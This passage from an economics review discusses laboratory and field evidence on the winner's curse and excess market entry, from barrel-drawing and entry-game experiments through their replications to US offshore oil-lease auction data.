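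Bankruptcy therefore improves the average bid partly by excluding people who could have learned to bid well. It also works only if few newcomers arrive to repeat the same mistakes. Even people who have taken part in several sessions earn much less than rational bidders would, though they usually make money.

### Why people fail to reason from winning

Bidders may fail to account for what winning implies about an item's value because they do not connect their rivals' bids with what those rivals know. Or they may understand the connection but fail to imagine, before they bid, that they have won, which is the only case in which their bid matters.

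Louis (2025), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking and the Winner's Curse*, separated these errors with a game. A barrel is equally likely to contain only good apples or a mixture of good and bad ones. A computer and a participant each draw an apple, look at it and put it back. The computer has first claim and takes the barrel if it drew a good apple. The participant can therefore get the barrel only if the computer drew a bad apple, which means the barrel is mixed, so the participant should always refuse it.

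The 97 students who played knew the computer's rule. When they had drawn a good apple and could not see the computer's choice, they correctly refused the barrel 31% of the time. When they saw the computer refuse first, the rate rose to 60%. Louis classed 32 students as right in both versions, 30 as wrong in both and 30 as right only when they saw the refusal. The other five seemed to choose at random.

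Students could sometimes pay to see the computer's choice. Those who needed to see the computer refuse paid most often, especially when a second draw from the barrel would have been most informative. They evidently understood that the computer's choice revealed information, but they had not worked out in advance what a refusal would mean. A statistical model of all the choices gives somewhat different shares: 51% of students ignored the link between the computer's choice and its information, 28% understood the link but did not think ahead, and 21% reasoned correctly.

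Bidders in ascending auctions also have to do less of this imagining, because they can watch their rivals drop out as the price rises. Kagel and Levin report that inexperienced bidders in groups of seven lost about half as much in ascending auctions as in sealed-bid ones. This was one reason governments used ascending auctions to sell radio spectrum.

Bidders have trouble forming beliefs as well as thinking ahead. Koch and Penczynski (2017), in *The Winner's Curse: Conditional Reasoning and Belief Formation*, found that overbidding fell when they changed an auction so that nobody had to work out what winning implied about the item's value. Helping participants form beliefs had an effect of similar size, and each difficulty made the other worse. Moser (2017), in *Hypothetical thinking and the winner's curse*, gave people feedback on their bids in advance, which reduced the error, though extra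 information sometimes did harm.

Ngangoué and Schotter (2022), in *The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle*, compared an ordinary common value auction with one in which bidders are uncertain about a probability instead of a value. The two auctions pose the same strategic problem, but participants overbid heavily only when the value was uncertain. If people were simply unable to reason about what winning implies, they should have overbid in both. Ngangoué and Schotter attribute the difference to how people form their estimates.

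### Stakes, time and feedback

Even the construction executives could expect to earn only about $100 for three hours of rational bidding. Such experiments cannot show how carefully a company would think before bidding $50 million, or what a bidder learns over ten years.

But companies may learn more slowly than students. Students in the laboratory see every bid, every signal and the true value within minutes. An oil company may wait years to find out what a tract held, and by then the people who prepared the bid may have changed jobs. Other employees may also resist lower bids. A geologist at a large oil company told Kagel that its bidding department had cut bids so far below the geologists' estimates that the company won very few tracts, and that the geologists, who wanted to drill, responded by raising their estimates.

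In Kagel and Levin's design, the experimenter gives bidders estimates of the item's value that are right on average and tells them the margin of error. This isolates bidders' failure to allow for the fact that the winner's estimate tends to be too high, but it does not test whether people who make their own estimates are too optimistic. Because the experimenter also decides who bids, these auctions cannot show whether the most optimistic people are the most likely to choose to bid.

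## Laboratory markets in which people choose whether to enter

Camerer and Lovallo ran eight sessions of 24 rounds, with 12 to 16 people in each session. At the start of a round, each participant had $10 and learned the market's capacity, c, which was 2, 4, 6 or 8. Everyone then decided at the same time whether to enter. People who stayed out kept their $10. The c highest-ranked entrants shared $50, and all other entrants lost their $10. With a capacity of 4, for example, the successful entrants earned $20, $15, $10 and $5.

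Ranks were random in half of the rounds and depended on skill in the other half. The experimenters measured skill with puzzles in two sessions and with a quiz on sports and current events in the other six. Participants took the test only after making all their entry decisions. Since the same people played both kinds of round, a general liking for risk cannot explain a difference in entry between the two.

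If E people enter a market with capacity c, and E is at least c, the industry profit (the entrants' combined earnings) is 50 − 10(E − c) dollars. It falls to zero when the number of entrants exceeds capacity by five. With a capacity of 4, for example, nine entrants break even as a group and ten lose money. When chance decides the ranks, people who care only about their average earnings should keep entering until industry profit is close to zero.

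Industry profit averaged $16.87 per round when chance determined the ranks and −$1.56 when skill did. That corresponds to about three more entrants than places in the chance rounds and about five more in the skill rounds. Participants were rather cautious in the chance rounds, but in the skill rounds they entered up to the break-even point or slightly beyond it.

Before each decision, participants also forecast how many people would enter, and they earned money for accurate forecasts. Suppose the capacity is 4 and a participant forecasts 10 entrants. By her own forecast, the entrants will lose $10 in total, or $1 each on average. If she enters to make money, she must expect to do better than the average entrant.

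Most forecasts of how many rivals would enter were unbiased, so participants had not simply overlooked the competition. According to Cain and colleagues, participants expected to make money themselves but expected the other entrants to lose money. Camerer and Lovallo concluded that overconfidence about relative skill was the main cause of the extra entry. Their reasoning assumes that people entered for the money, but someone who enjoys being tested might enter a contest even if she expects to lose a dollar.

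### People who volunteered for a trivia contest

For four of the sessions, Camerer and Lovallo told people during recruitment that their earnings would depend on their knowledge of sports and current events. Participants in the other four sessions did not know this when they signed up. Ranking participants by skill lowered average industry profit by about $9 in the sessions where they had not been told, from $19.79 to $10.83, and by about $27 in the sessions where they had, from $13.96 to −$13.13.

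Only the participants who had volunteered to be tested clearly lost money as a group. In the other sessions, more people entered when ranks depended on skill than when they depended on chance, but not more than the market could support. By Camerer and Lovallo's benchmark, excess entry therefore occurred mainly among the volunteers.

Camerer and Lovallo attributed the larger drop to reference group neglect. A student who knows more about sport than 70% of her university would beat 70% of a random group of students. If only the better half of the university volunteers for a sports quiz, she will beat 40% of the people in the room. Volunteers who still think they are better than 70% of their rivals will enter too often.

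But the comparison does not isolate this mistake. People who overrate their knowledge of sport are more likely than others to answer an advertisement for a sports quiz, so the volunteers may have overrated their own knowledge as well as underrated the competition. Quiz scores would have shown whether the volunteers were a stronger field, but Camerer and Lovallo did not report them.

### Two replications with men and women

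Six of the eight original sessions, including all four with trivia volunteers, had only men. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the game with both sexes. Their first experiment, in New Zealand, had 59 men and 59 women and followed the original closely, but used mazes instead of the puzzles. The second, in the Czech Republic, had 56 men and 56 women. It ranked people by how well they added numbers, a task on which earlier research had found no difference between the sexes.

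The table gives the average industry profit per round. The Czech experiment used amounts ten times as large in local currency, so its figures are divided by ten.

| Experiment | Ordinary recruits, chance ranks | Ordinary recruits, skill ranks | Volunteers for the task, chance ranks | Volunteers for the task, skill ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, United States | 19.79 | 10.83 | 13.96 | −13.13 |
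| New Zealand | 25.21 | 23.75 | 33.33 | 28.54 |
| Czech Republic | 26.04 | 21.04 | 21.04 | 20.42 |

In both replications, skill ranks lowered profit by about 3 overall, compared with 18 in the original, and neither drop was statistically significant. With skill ranks, an average of about half a person more entered per round in New Zealand and a third of a person more in the Czech Republic. Entrants made money on average in every condition. Recruiting people for the task did not significantly widen the gap between chance and skill ranks in either country. Support for the original result is strongest when the two New Zealand sessions with mazes, which used a different order of capacities, are left out. The drop is then a little over $4, which Danková and Servátka treat as weak evidence of an effect.

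They present their results as a sign that the original finding does not hold when women take part. Women in New Zealand did behave differently, entering in 43% of their decisions in the ordinary sessions but only 27% in the sessions for volunteers. Their caution in the volunteer sessions was sensible, since they scored lower on the quiz than the men did. But the men did not reproduce the original result either. Male volunteers entered 48% of the time and other men 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Skill ranks did not raise entry significantly more among men than among women in either experiment. The women's caution therefore cannot fully explain why the effect disappeared.

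The volunteers' test scores suggest another explanation, because in both countries the volunteers did no better than the ordinary recruits. If an invitation to a trivia contest does not attract people who know more trivia, the field is no stronger than usual, and entrants have no extra competition to neglect. Danková and Servátka invited people by email from a laboratory's database, and nobody knows how closely this resembled the original recruitment. They also point out that they ran their experiments in other countries about two decades later, and without the MBA students who took part in two of the original sessions.

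Neither the original experiment nor the replications have much data. The main tests in both papers treat every round as a separate observation, although the same dozen or so people make the decisions throughout a session. The original effect is therefore less certain than its very small p-value suggests, and the replications could have missed a modest effect. But the replications do make an effect of the original size look unlikely among ordinary student participants.

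### Easy and hard contests

Whether people enter too often also depends on how hard the task is. Cain and colleagues report that Moore and Cain (2007) and Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007) both found that too many people enter contests of easy skills and too few enter contests of hard ones. In Moore and Cain's experiment, the excess entry into easy contests persisted through 12 rounds with full feedback.

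Cain and colleagues measured the cost of such crowding. In their first experiment, 160 people took an easy and a hard quiz and then, in groups of 40, chose which of the two to compete on. One contest had a prize of $90 and the other $45, and a higher rank earned more tickets in the draw for the prize. To make the two contests equally worthwhile, about two-thirds of participants should have chosen the larger prize. Instead, about two-thirds chose the easy quiz, and the size of its prize made little difference.

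The easy contest was worth an average of $2.52 to its entrants, and the hard one $5.09. Of the 107 people in the easy contest, 74 would have had better prospects in the hard one, while only 11 of the 53 people in the hard contest would have gained by switching.

Participants expected 59% of people to choose the easy quiz, not far below the true figure. In a second experiment, half of the participants estimated other people's scores and choices before making their own choice. This did not reduce entry to the easy contest. Cain and colleagues concluded that people do think about their rivals but underrate them, because they know less about other people's scores than about their own.

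People assigned a hard task tend to think they are worse at it than others, yet founders in difficult industries often seem very confident. Cain and colleagues explain the difference by pointing out that founders choose their industry, while everyone in the studies that found low confidence had to do the hard task. When people can choose, most avoid the hard task, and the minority who enter believe they have an advantage. A hard market can therefore have confident entrants without having too many of them.

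Their data suggest that this confidence can be justified. In the first experiment, people who entered the hard contest thought they had beaten the average score on the hard quiz by about 0.5 questions and had actually beaten it by 0.6. People who entered the easy contest thought they were 0.3 questions above the average on the easy quiz but were 0.2 below it. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that the hard contest attracted people who were good at the hard quiz.

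The second experiment also let people decline both contests and take a 10% chance of $15 instead. The 24 people who took that option believed their scores on the easy quiz were about two questions below average, and they were right to within half a question. So the people who stayed out had good reason to, even though entrants as a group crowded into the wrong contest.

To look for the same pattern outside the laboratory, Cain and colleagues asked 277 people at Carnegie Mellon University how well they understood what it takes to run a successful business in various industries. Across 118 industries, those that people felt they understood better had more new firms relative to their size. People rated food shops and restaurants as easy, and mining and forestry as hard. The comparison controlled for perceived barriers to entry, but the people who rated the industries were not the people who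 had entered them. People may also think an industry is easy because they see many others starting businesses in it, and a high rate of entry is not necessarily excessive.

Quiz difficulty might help explain why the entry games gave different results. In New Zealand, participants answered only about 12 of the 30 questions correctly. If they had expected a hard quiz, they would have had little reason to think they would outrank others. But they chose whether to enter before seeing the questions, and without scores from the original experiment, nobody can compare how hard the two quizzes were.

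### A taste for betting on oneself

In the chance rounds of Camerer and Lovallo's game, a participant could work out her odds from the number of entrants she expected, but in the skill rounds she could not. Most people dislike ambiguous bets, which are bets with unknown odds. But the psychologists Chip Heath and Amos Tversky found in 1991 that people often prefer them when the outcome depends on something they know about. For example, people who consider themselves experts on football would rather bet on a match than on a random draw.

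Grieco and Hogarth (2004) argue in *Excess entry, ambiguity seeking, and competence* that this preference could have produced the original result without any overconfidence. They gave students in Barcelona a 20-question test, with either two possible answers per question (easy) or five (hard). The students then made six choices between a gamble with a 50% chance of winning and one whose odds depended on how their test score ranked against the others'. A control group chose between the same 50% gambles and gambles with unknown odds unrelated to skill.

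Students chose the gamble on their own rank 47% of the time, while the control group chose the unknown odds 33% of the time. Whether students overestimated their scores made no clear difference. Those who took the hard version overestimated their scores by 2.4 questions on average, and those who took the easy version underestimated theirs by 1.8, but both groups bet on themselves about equally often.

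This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the gambles paid out according to relative performance, while Grieco and Hogarth measured overestimation of absolute scores. When they later asked students about their standing relative to others, the answers implied an average chance of winning of 58%. A student who believes she has a 58% chance has reason to prefer betting on her own rank to a 50% gamble, even if she has no special liking for unknown odds. The true average was also 58%, because some low scorers had left before the gambles. Grieco and Hogarth removed the eight highest scorers to bring the true average down to 50%, and the difference from the control group remained. But removing those scorers did not change what the other students believed about their odds.

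They also report a form of reference group neglect that does not involve volunteers. After learning their raw scores, students who had taken the hard version bet on themselves much less often, and those who had taken the easy version did so more often. Their rivals had taken the same version, so a low score on a hard test did not necessarily mean a low rank. Some adjustment was reasonable, though, because a student with a disappointing score could not be sure whether the test was hard or she had done badly.

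In *The Impact of Overconfidence and Ambiguity Seeking on Market Entry*, Gutierrez, Åstebro and Obloj (2020) tried to separate the effect of confidence from that of a taste for ambiguity. They changed how confident participants were in their skills and then let them decide whether to enter a market. Regardless of their confidence, participants sought out ambiguity when the result depended on their skill, and this raised entry. Whether excess entry occurred depended on how intense the competition was and on whether skill decided the outcome.

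*Unpacking Overconfident Behavior* (2022) uses a more direct method that measures each person's belief and taste separately. The experimenter first adjusts a target score until the participant is indifferent between betting that she will exceed it and betting that she will fall below it. Both bets are on her own performance, so any liking for such bets cancels out, and her indifference means she thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. The experimenter then finds the lottery with known odds that she considers as good as a bet on exceeding that score. If that lottery has a 60% chance of winning, she values a bet on herself more than her belief justifies, because she thinks her chance of exceeding the score is only 50%.

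In the first experiment, 58 students took a reasoning test. On average, they valued a bet on their own score that they believed had a 50% chance of success as much as a lottery with a 69% chance. For bets on their rank, the figure was 63%. Their beliefs implied an expected score of 50%, but they bet as if they expected the 55% they achieved. A researcher who inferred beliefs from the bets alone would have called the students well calibrated, when they were underconfident and liked betting on themselves.

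The second experiment gave some people an easy test and others a hard one. After the easy test, people expected to rank at about the 70th percentile and ranked at the 60th on average. After the hard test, they expected the 47th and ranked at the 58th. (Both true averages exceed 50 partly because of how the researchers counted ties.) When people thought they had a 50% chance of reaching a given rank, they valued a bet on doing so as much as a lottery with a 62% chance of winning after the easy test, and one with a 53% chance after the hard test. Easy tasks thus encourage people to compete both by making them think they are better than others and by making a bet on themselves more attractive at the same perceived odds. But when people thought they had a 75% chance of reaching a rank, they valued the bet less than a 75% lottery on average after either test.

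Two participants may each estimate their chance of success at 45%, yet only the one who enjoys testing herself enters. She may lose money, but she has not misjudged her skill, and better information about her rivals would not necessarily keep her out.

### When most people can reasonably expect to be above average

Surveys in which most drivers say that they are better than average may not show overplacement, even though only half can be in the top half. Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra argued in 2011 that such answers may be rational. Suppose half of all drivers are skilled and never cause accidents, each of the rest has a 40% chance of causing one in a given year, and nobody knows at first which kind they are. After a year, 20% of drivers have caused an accident and know that they are unskilled. Of the other 80%, five in eight are skilled, so everyone in that group can correctly say, "I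 am probably in the better half."

Nobody in this example is overconfident. On average, drivers put their chance of being skilled at 50%, which is correct. But 80% of them would rather bet on their own skill than on a coin toss. Benoît and Dubra call this pattern apparent overconfidence. To show actual overconfidence, a researcher must know how sure people are, as well as which half they place themselves in.

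In 2005, Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini tried to improve on surveys by letting people vote on how to award a bonus. It could go to those who scored in the top half of the group on a vocabulary test, or each person could roll a die for a 50% chance of receiving it. When the money was real and the test was difficult, only 39% voted for the test, which seemed to show that people thought they were worse than others.

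In *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, Protte (2025) repeated this difficult, paid version online with German speakers. Everyone could win under the die roll, so people might have voted for it out of generosity. Protte therefore added a second version of the lottery with exactly 50 winners out of 100. This made no real difference, as the test received 74% of the votes against a lottery like the original and 72% against the new one.

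The reversal may have to do with the test's difficulty. Protte used word analogies instead of vocabulary, and participants answered an average of 12.8 of 20 correctly. Scores in the original were about 7 on the hard test and 16 on the easy one, so Protte's test was closer in difficulty to the easy one, although participants rated it as difficult. Before voting, they had also answered most of the sample questions correctly. Of those who got all three right, 83% voted for the test, compared with 10% of those who got none right.

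Benoît and Dubra's argument applies directly to these votes. Three-quarters of a group can each have a better than even chance of finishing in the top half, as the drivers did. The score predictions are harder to explain this way. On average, participants expected to answer 13.9 questions correctly and thought the group average would be 13.0, although their actual scores could not average more than the group average. Even so, good results on easy sample questions could have led careful people to this mistake on a single test. Protte also points to studies that met Benoît and Dubra's stricter criteria and still found overconfident behaviour, including one by Benoît and colleagues in 2014.

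### Which part of the original finding stands

Apparent overconfidence could explain extra entry in the skill rounds as long as the entrants made money, but it cannot so easily explain a loss. If everyone who enters expects at least to break even, and these expectations are right on average, entrants as a group should at least break even. In Camerer and Lovallo's experiment, the ordinary recruits made an average profit of $10.83 in the skill rounds, while the trivia volunteers lost an average of $13.13. The volunteers' losses need another explanation, such as a real bias, enjoyment of being tested, or an unusual set of people in four sessions.

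Those four sessions are therefore the original paper's strongest evidence for harmful overconfidence, but Danková and Servátka did not come close to reproducing their results. Reference group neglect remains a plausible mistake, but the experiment that introduced the term does not establish how common it is. These games also do not support the general claim that people enter too often whenever skill decides the outcome.

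The link between relative confidence and entry is better supported. In both of Cain and colleagues' experiments, people tended to compete where they thought they had an advantage over others. In Protte's study, 87% of those who expected to beat the group average voted for the test, compared with 41% of the rest. Other motives seem to matter too, since many of the rest still voted for the test and some participants wrote that they wanted control over the outcome. Random error also plays a part, as Hogarth and Karelaia's model implies. An experiment presented at Warwick Business School found that both confidence and fallible judgement helped to explain entry.

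In all of these contests, success depends on being better than other people. The experimenter announces the size of the prize, so a participant can misjudge her rank among rivals without misjudging the prize. An oil company that enters an auction, by contrast, has to estimate how much oil a tract holds, and that amount does not depend on which company is best at drilling. The entry games therefore support the second link, from a favourable estimate to a decision to go ahead, for estimates of relative skill. They do not show whether people who overestimate the value of a venture itself are also more likely to enter.

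## Oil-lease auctions: bids compared with what the tracts were worth

In the early 1960s, Atlantic Refining won nearly every tract it bid on at a sale of drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico, which strained its budget for a couple of years. Ed Capen, who worked there, recalls in AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved* that the managers realized they had overbid and asked the research department for help. In the first attempt to correct this, the geologists lowered their estimates of the chance of success, the geophysicists reduced the size of the deposits they expected, and a researcher, Bill Campbell, took off another 30% or so. Nobody knew about the others' cuts, and the company bought nothing at the next sale.

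Campbell and a colleague, Bob Clapp, then built a computer simulation of the bidding. It led to the advice that a company should bid about 30% of what it thinks a lease is worth, depending on the competition and the uncertainty. In the earlier example of five firms bidding for rights worth $10 million, the firm with the $17 million estimate would have won with a bid of $5.1 million and made $4.9 million. Atlantic, which became Atlantic Richfield, used the method from 1967 for more than thirty years. Capen remembers one sale at which it saved the company about $300 million. He also says that many managers disliked it because they wanted to win leases.

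In 1971, Capen, Clapp and Campbell claimed that the whole industry had the same problem. In a passage that Thaler quotes, they wrote that since 1950 the Gulf had "paid off at something less than the local credit union", and they blamed the winner's curse.

Kagel and Levin mention a more sceptical reading. If a company can persuade its rivals that they are all bidding too much, they all pay the government less. Atlantic's own vice-president for research called the decision to publish "legalized collusion". Companies may therefore have had a motive to spread the argument whether or not it was true, so testing it requires comparing their bids with what the tracts were worth.

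### How the government sells a lease

The US government has leased offshore tracts since 1954. A typical tract covers 5,000 or 5,760 acres. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, describe the usual steps in the early decades:

1. The government announces that an area is available, and companies nominate the tracts they would like it to offer.
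2. A geophysical company carries out a seismic survey, which uses sound waves to map the rock below the seabed. About six oil companies typically share the cost of roughly $12 million for an area of fifty tracts. They may not drill before the sale.
3. Each company interprets the data for itself, rejects at least half of the tracts and studies the others more closely.
4. Each company submits a separate sealed bid for every tract it wants. The government announces all the bids, and the highest bidder usually gets the tract and pays what it bid.
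5. The winner has five years to start exploring. If it finds enough oil or gas to produce, it also pays the government a sixth of the revenue.

Companies employ scouts to watch their rivals' surveys, so they know who is interested in an area but not which tracts those rivals have rejected.

These sales suit the question because the government records every well and its output. A researcher can take a tract's later production, value it at the prices on the day of the sale, discount it to that day, subtract drilling costs and the government's share, and compare the result with the bid. Oil prices barely changed in real terms between 1950 and 1973, so bidders in the early sales had good reason to expect prices to stay the same. The calculation leaves out taxes and the cost of surveys, which makes the leases look somewhat more profitable than they were.

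### Disagreement about the industry's returns

Thaler cites an analysis by Walter Mead and two colleagues of 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969. The companies lost an average of $192,128 per lease, and only 22% of the leases made a profit. In *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987) studied 1,200 leases from the same years but found an average profit of $1.63 million in 1972 dollars.

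The two teams made different assumptions about prices and discount rates. Mead and his colleagues discounted future income at 12.5% a year without adjusting for inflation, while Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau used 5% after inflation. The higher rate greatly lowers the present value of an investment that may take fifteen years to pay back. But the rise in the price of oil from $3 to $35 a barrel between 1970 and 1981, which no bidder could have foreseen, pushed Mead's figures up.

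The claim that the industry earned less than a credit union therefore depends on the assumptions. The large number of dry tracts also does not show that companies bid too much, since one big discovery can pay for many failures. Evidence of the winner's curse has to come from how profits varied between tracts and between companies.

### Half the winning bid

Of the 1,200 tracts, 1,056 were wildcat tracts, in areas where nobody had drilled, and 144 were drainage tracts, which lie next to a discovery. On both kinds, the gap between the two highest bids averaged about half the winning bid. A company that paid $10 million could typically have won with a little over $5 million if it had known its rivals' bids.

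The gap has hardly changed since. *Recent U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Lease Bidding* (Haile, Hendricks and Porter, 2010) puts it at 44% of the winning bid for 1954–1979 and between 40% and 48% in each later period up to 2002. Three-dimensional seismic surveys became common in the 1990s and gave companies much better information, but the gap did not shrink. *Winner's curse* (Walls) reports that for deep-water tracts in the central Gulf between 2010 and 2018, the winner bid on average slightly more than twice as much as the runner-up. In 2012 the Norwegian company Statoil bid $126 million more than it needed to for a single tract.

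These gaps measure only what the winner could have saved by knowing the other bids, although Walls calls them overbidding and treats them as a warning of the winner's curse. A company that pays $20 million when its nearest rival offered $8 million has done well if the tract yields $50 million. Large gaps are good evidence that companies judge the same tract very differently, which is the first step in the argument about optimist selection. But they would exist even if every company deducted the right amount from its estimate.

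The method that Walls describes for choosing a bid is incomplete because it doesn't account for the fact that winning suggests the estimate was too high. It multiplies the chance of winning by the difference between the estimated value and the bid, and picks the bid with the highest result. For one tract with an estimated value of $30 million, the best bid is $4.2 million. That bid is low only because a low bid had a fair chance of winning. The method keeps the estimate at $30 million whether the company wins or loses.

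### Losses on the most popular tracts

Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found that profits on wildcat tracts tended to fall as the number of bidders rose. On tracts with seven or more bidders, the winners lost money on average, although these tracts were quite valuable.

This is what should happen if companies ignore the winner's curse, which grows with the number of bidders. But it could also happen if companies understood the curse and did not know how many rivals they faced. In the numerical example used earlier, the highest estimate is too high by 18 on average with four bidders and by 24 with nine. A company that cannot tell whether it has three rivals or eight might deduct 21 from its estimate every time. On average, it would then make 3 when it won against three rivals and lose 3 when it won against eight. It would lose money on popular tracts even though its bidding was sensible on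 average.

Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau thought the second explanation more plausible, though they could not rule out the first. Inexperience does not seem to be the explanation, since the popular tracts did relatively worse in later sales. They suggested that companies may have bid cautiously at first, seen good returns, and then bid too aggressively in the late 1960s.

They also looked at 18 companies and groups of companies separately. For each one, they calculated what it would have earned if it had won every tract it bid on at the price it offered. They then multiplied all of its bids by the same number, left its rivals' bids unchanged, and looked for the number that would have given the highest total profit. A company that bid well should get a number close to 1. The table gives five examples, with profits in millions of 1972 dollars.

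| Company | Tracts won | Profit per tract won | Profit per tract if all its bids had won | Most profitable multiple of its bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 164 | 3.25 | 5.09 | 0.85 |
| Standard Oil of California | 125 | 1.57 | 5.76 | 0.30 |
| Forest | 57 | −0.17 | 3.81 | 1.10 |
| Phillips | 33 | −2.76 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Texaco | 44 | −8.50 | −1.18 | 0.15 |

All five companies did worse on the tracts they won than they would have done across all the tracts they bid on. This would be expected if companies win where they have overestimated. But part of the difference arose because valuable tracts attracted more bidders, so any one company was less likely to win them.

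Texaco is the clearest case of a company that generally overvalued tracts. It chose reasonable places to drill, since the tracts it bid on were worth something on average before the cost of the bid. But it bid so much that it would have lost money even if it had won them all. Forest seems to have bid sensibly but been unlucky.

For 12 of the 18 companies, the most profitable multiple was below 1, and for five it was above 1. Luck alone should produce errors in both directions, so the imbalance suggests that some companies bid too much. The evidence is not overwhelming, because the companies bid on many of the same tracts and one or two big discoveries could change a company's result. The cost of the error also varied widely. By cutting its bids, Shell would have raised its total profit only from $533 million to $557 million, while Standard Oil of California would have raised its profit from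 $196 million to $358 million.

### Tracts next to a discovery

In an auction for a drainage tract, a company that owns the neighbouring tract has already drilled there and has a good idea of how far the oil extends. An outsider has only seismic surveys and whatever production it can observe. The outsider faces an extreme form of the winner's curse, because it is most likely to win when the neighbour has decided that the tract is worth little.

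Hendricks and Porter (1988), in *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information*, explain why outsiders should sometimes bid. If outsiders always stayed away, the neighbour would offer only the minimum price, even for an excellent tract, and an outsider could profit by offering slightly more. In theory, outsiders should bid often enough to stop the neighbour from getting tracts so cheaply, but cautiously enough to break even on average. The neighbour should profit from what it knows and win at least half of the tracts.

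The results for 114 drainage tracts sold between 1959 and 1969 fit these predictions closely. At least one outsider bid on more than two-thirds of them. Outsiders lost money on tracts where no neighbour bid, made money on those they won against a neighbour, and roughly broke even overall. Neighbours won 62% of the tracts they bid on and made large profits. According to Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, informed winners kept 42% of the value of their drainage tracts as profit, compared with 6% for uninformed winners and 23% for the winners of wildcat tracts.

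Outsiders broke even, which they could not have done by relying on their own estimates alone. They must have bid low enough for their gains on good tracts to cover their losses on the ones the neighbours did not want. This is some of the best evidence that experienced bidders lower their bids to allow for rivals' better information, since the researchers knew who had that information and did not have to infer it from the bids.

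### Whether bidders allowed for the winner's curse

Most leases were wildcat tracts, where no bidder had such an advantage. To test the bidding there, Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter needed a better measure of competition than the number of bids, which depends partly on the companies' estimates of what the tract is worth. They counted how many of the twelve largest bidders had bid on the tract or others nearby, which suggests that those companies had surveyed the area. Of the 1,253 tracts they compared, all from sales between 1954 and 1970, 752 had seven or more of these potential bidders and 501 had six or fewer.

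For bids of each size, they compared the average value of all the tracts large companies bid on with the average value of the tracts those companies won. The tracts they won were worth less on average, and the difference measures how much a company should lower its estimate of a tract's value on learning that it has won. For bids of $1 million in 1982 dollars, the difference was about $2 million on the less contested tracts and $5 million on the more contested ones. Averaged over all bids, it was $2.73 million and $6.13 million. The effect that Capen, Clapp and Campbell described was therefore large, and it grew with competition, as the theory predicts.

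But the large companies as a group had allowed for the winner's curse. They bid less than the average value of the tracts they won, at every level of bidding and in both groups of tracts. If they had ignored the curse, profits should have been significantly lower on the more contested tracts, but they were not.

This helps to explain the earlier finding about popular tracts. Winners lost money on tracts that drew bids from seven or more companies, but not on tracts that were likely to interest seven or more. The more contested tracts usually received only about four or five bids. A company can find out who is interested in an area, but not who will bid on a tract. The contrast therefore suggests that companies allowed sensibly for the competition they expected and lost money when more rivals bid than they had expected.

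Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter then asked a harder question, which was whether companies had bid the right amount. Suppose a company bids $4 million and has a 50% chance of winning, and each extra $100,000 would raise that chance by one percentage point. Raising the bid by $100,000 would cost it $50,000 on average, because it would pay the extra money in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. For this to be worthwhile, the additional 1% of wins would have to bring in more than $5 million each. A company that stops at exactly $4 million must therefore believe that the tract is worth $9 million in the cases where its best rival has bid about the same. In general, the value implied by a bid b is

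b + G(b)/g(b),

where G(b) is the chance that the highest rival bid is below b, and g(b) is the rate at which this chance rises with the bid. Both are calculated for a company that has itself bid b, since a high bid makes high rival bids more likely.

The researchers compared these implied values with what tracts turned out to be worth when the company's bid and the highest rival bid were about equal. On the more contested tracts, the two figures were close for most bids, with some differences for bids below $500,000 and above $10 million. On the less contested tracts, bids above about $1 million implied higher values than the tracts really had. Companies had overestimated these tracts and bid too much, which reduced their profits, but they still made money on them on average.

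They also tested a model in which companies judge their chances of winning correctly but ignore what winning implies about the tract. They rejected this model for both groups. So weak competition alone does not explain the low bids, although it could under the method Walls describes.

The companies may have been less careful than these results suggest. The tests mostly combine the twelve largest bidders, which can hide bad bidding by one of them. When the researchers tested companies individually, most passed, but Texaco again bid more than its tracts were worth on average, even before any allowance for winning. The production records also run to 1991, and high oil prices after 1973 may have led companies to extract more than they had planned. If so, the records make the tracts look more valuable than bidders had reason to expect.

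If bidders knew things about a tract that the researchers could not observe, its implied and actual values could differ even when everyone had bid correctly. The evidence of overbidding on less contested tracts is therefore less certain than the finding that companies bid below the value of the tracts they won.

### Differences in estimates or in costs

All of this assumes that each tract has a common value, meaning that it is worth the same to every company. If companies differed mainly in their costs, a high bid would not be a sign of optimism.

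Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter think that companies' costs differ too little to explain the gap between the highest bid, which averaged more than $6 million, and the second-highest, which averaged about $3 million. Surveying a tract cost less than $1 million, and drilling an exploratory well cost about $1 million. Small differences of opinion about the chance of finding oil could easily explain the gap, because a large field is worth so much. If the bids had reflected only each company's private circumstances, they would also imply profits of around $20 million per tract, which is implausibly high for a business that many companies could enter.

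They accept that both elements are probably present and that researchers cannot separate them using bids alone. Another difficulty is that companies see features of a tract that researchers do not, and these features affect both how many companies bid and how much they offer. Compiani, Haile and Sant'Anna (2020) address this problem in *Common Values, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Endogenous Entry in US Offshore Oil Lease Auctions*.

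### Did companies agree to bid less?

Cartel members also bid less than a tract is worth, so low bids alone do not show that companies were correcting for the winner's curse. But when a cartel holds prices down, any member could gain by secretly bidding more. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found that most of the companies they studied would instead have earned more by bidding less. They saw little sign of collusion, although they could not rule out that some companies took turns on particular tracts.

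The case for collusion is stronger on drainage tracts. Hendricks and Porter counted 74 tracts with more than one neighbouring owner, and on fewer than a quarter of them did more than one neighbour bid. Neighbours earned about as much on these tracts as on those with a single neighbour, although competition should have reduced their profits. Hendricks and Porter concluded that neighbours had probably coordinated their bids, which the law allowed them to do by bidding jointly. Such coordination does not undermine the finding about outsiders, because they were bidding against the neighbours as a group.

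If the 1971 article was meant to persuade companies to bid less, it had no lasting success. According to Haile and colleagues, the average winning bid rose from $12.3 million in 1954–1979 to $16.8 million in 1980–1982, in constant dollars. The average fell to about $1 million after 1983, but in that year the government began to offer most of the Gulf at every sale. Companies could then spread their bids over thousands of tracts, and most tracts that sold received only one bid. Haile and colleagues list collusion among neighbours as one possible cause of the decline and leave the question open.

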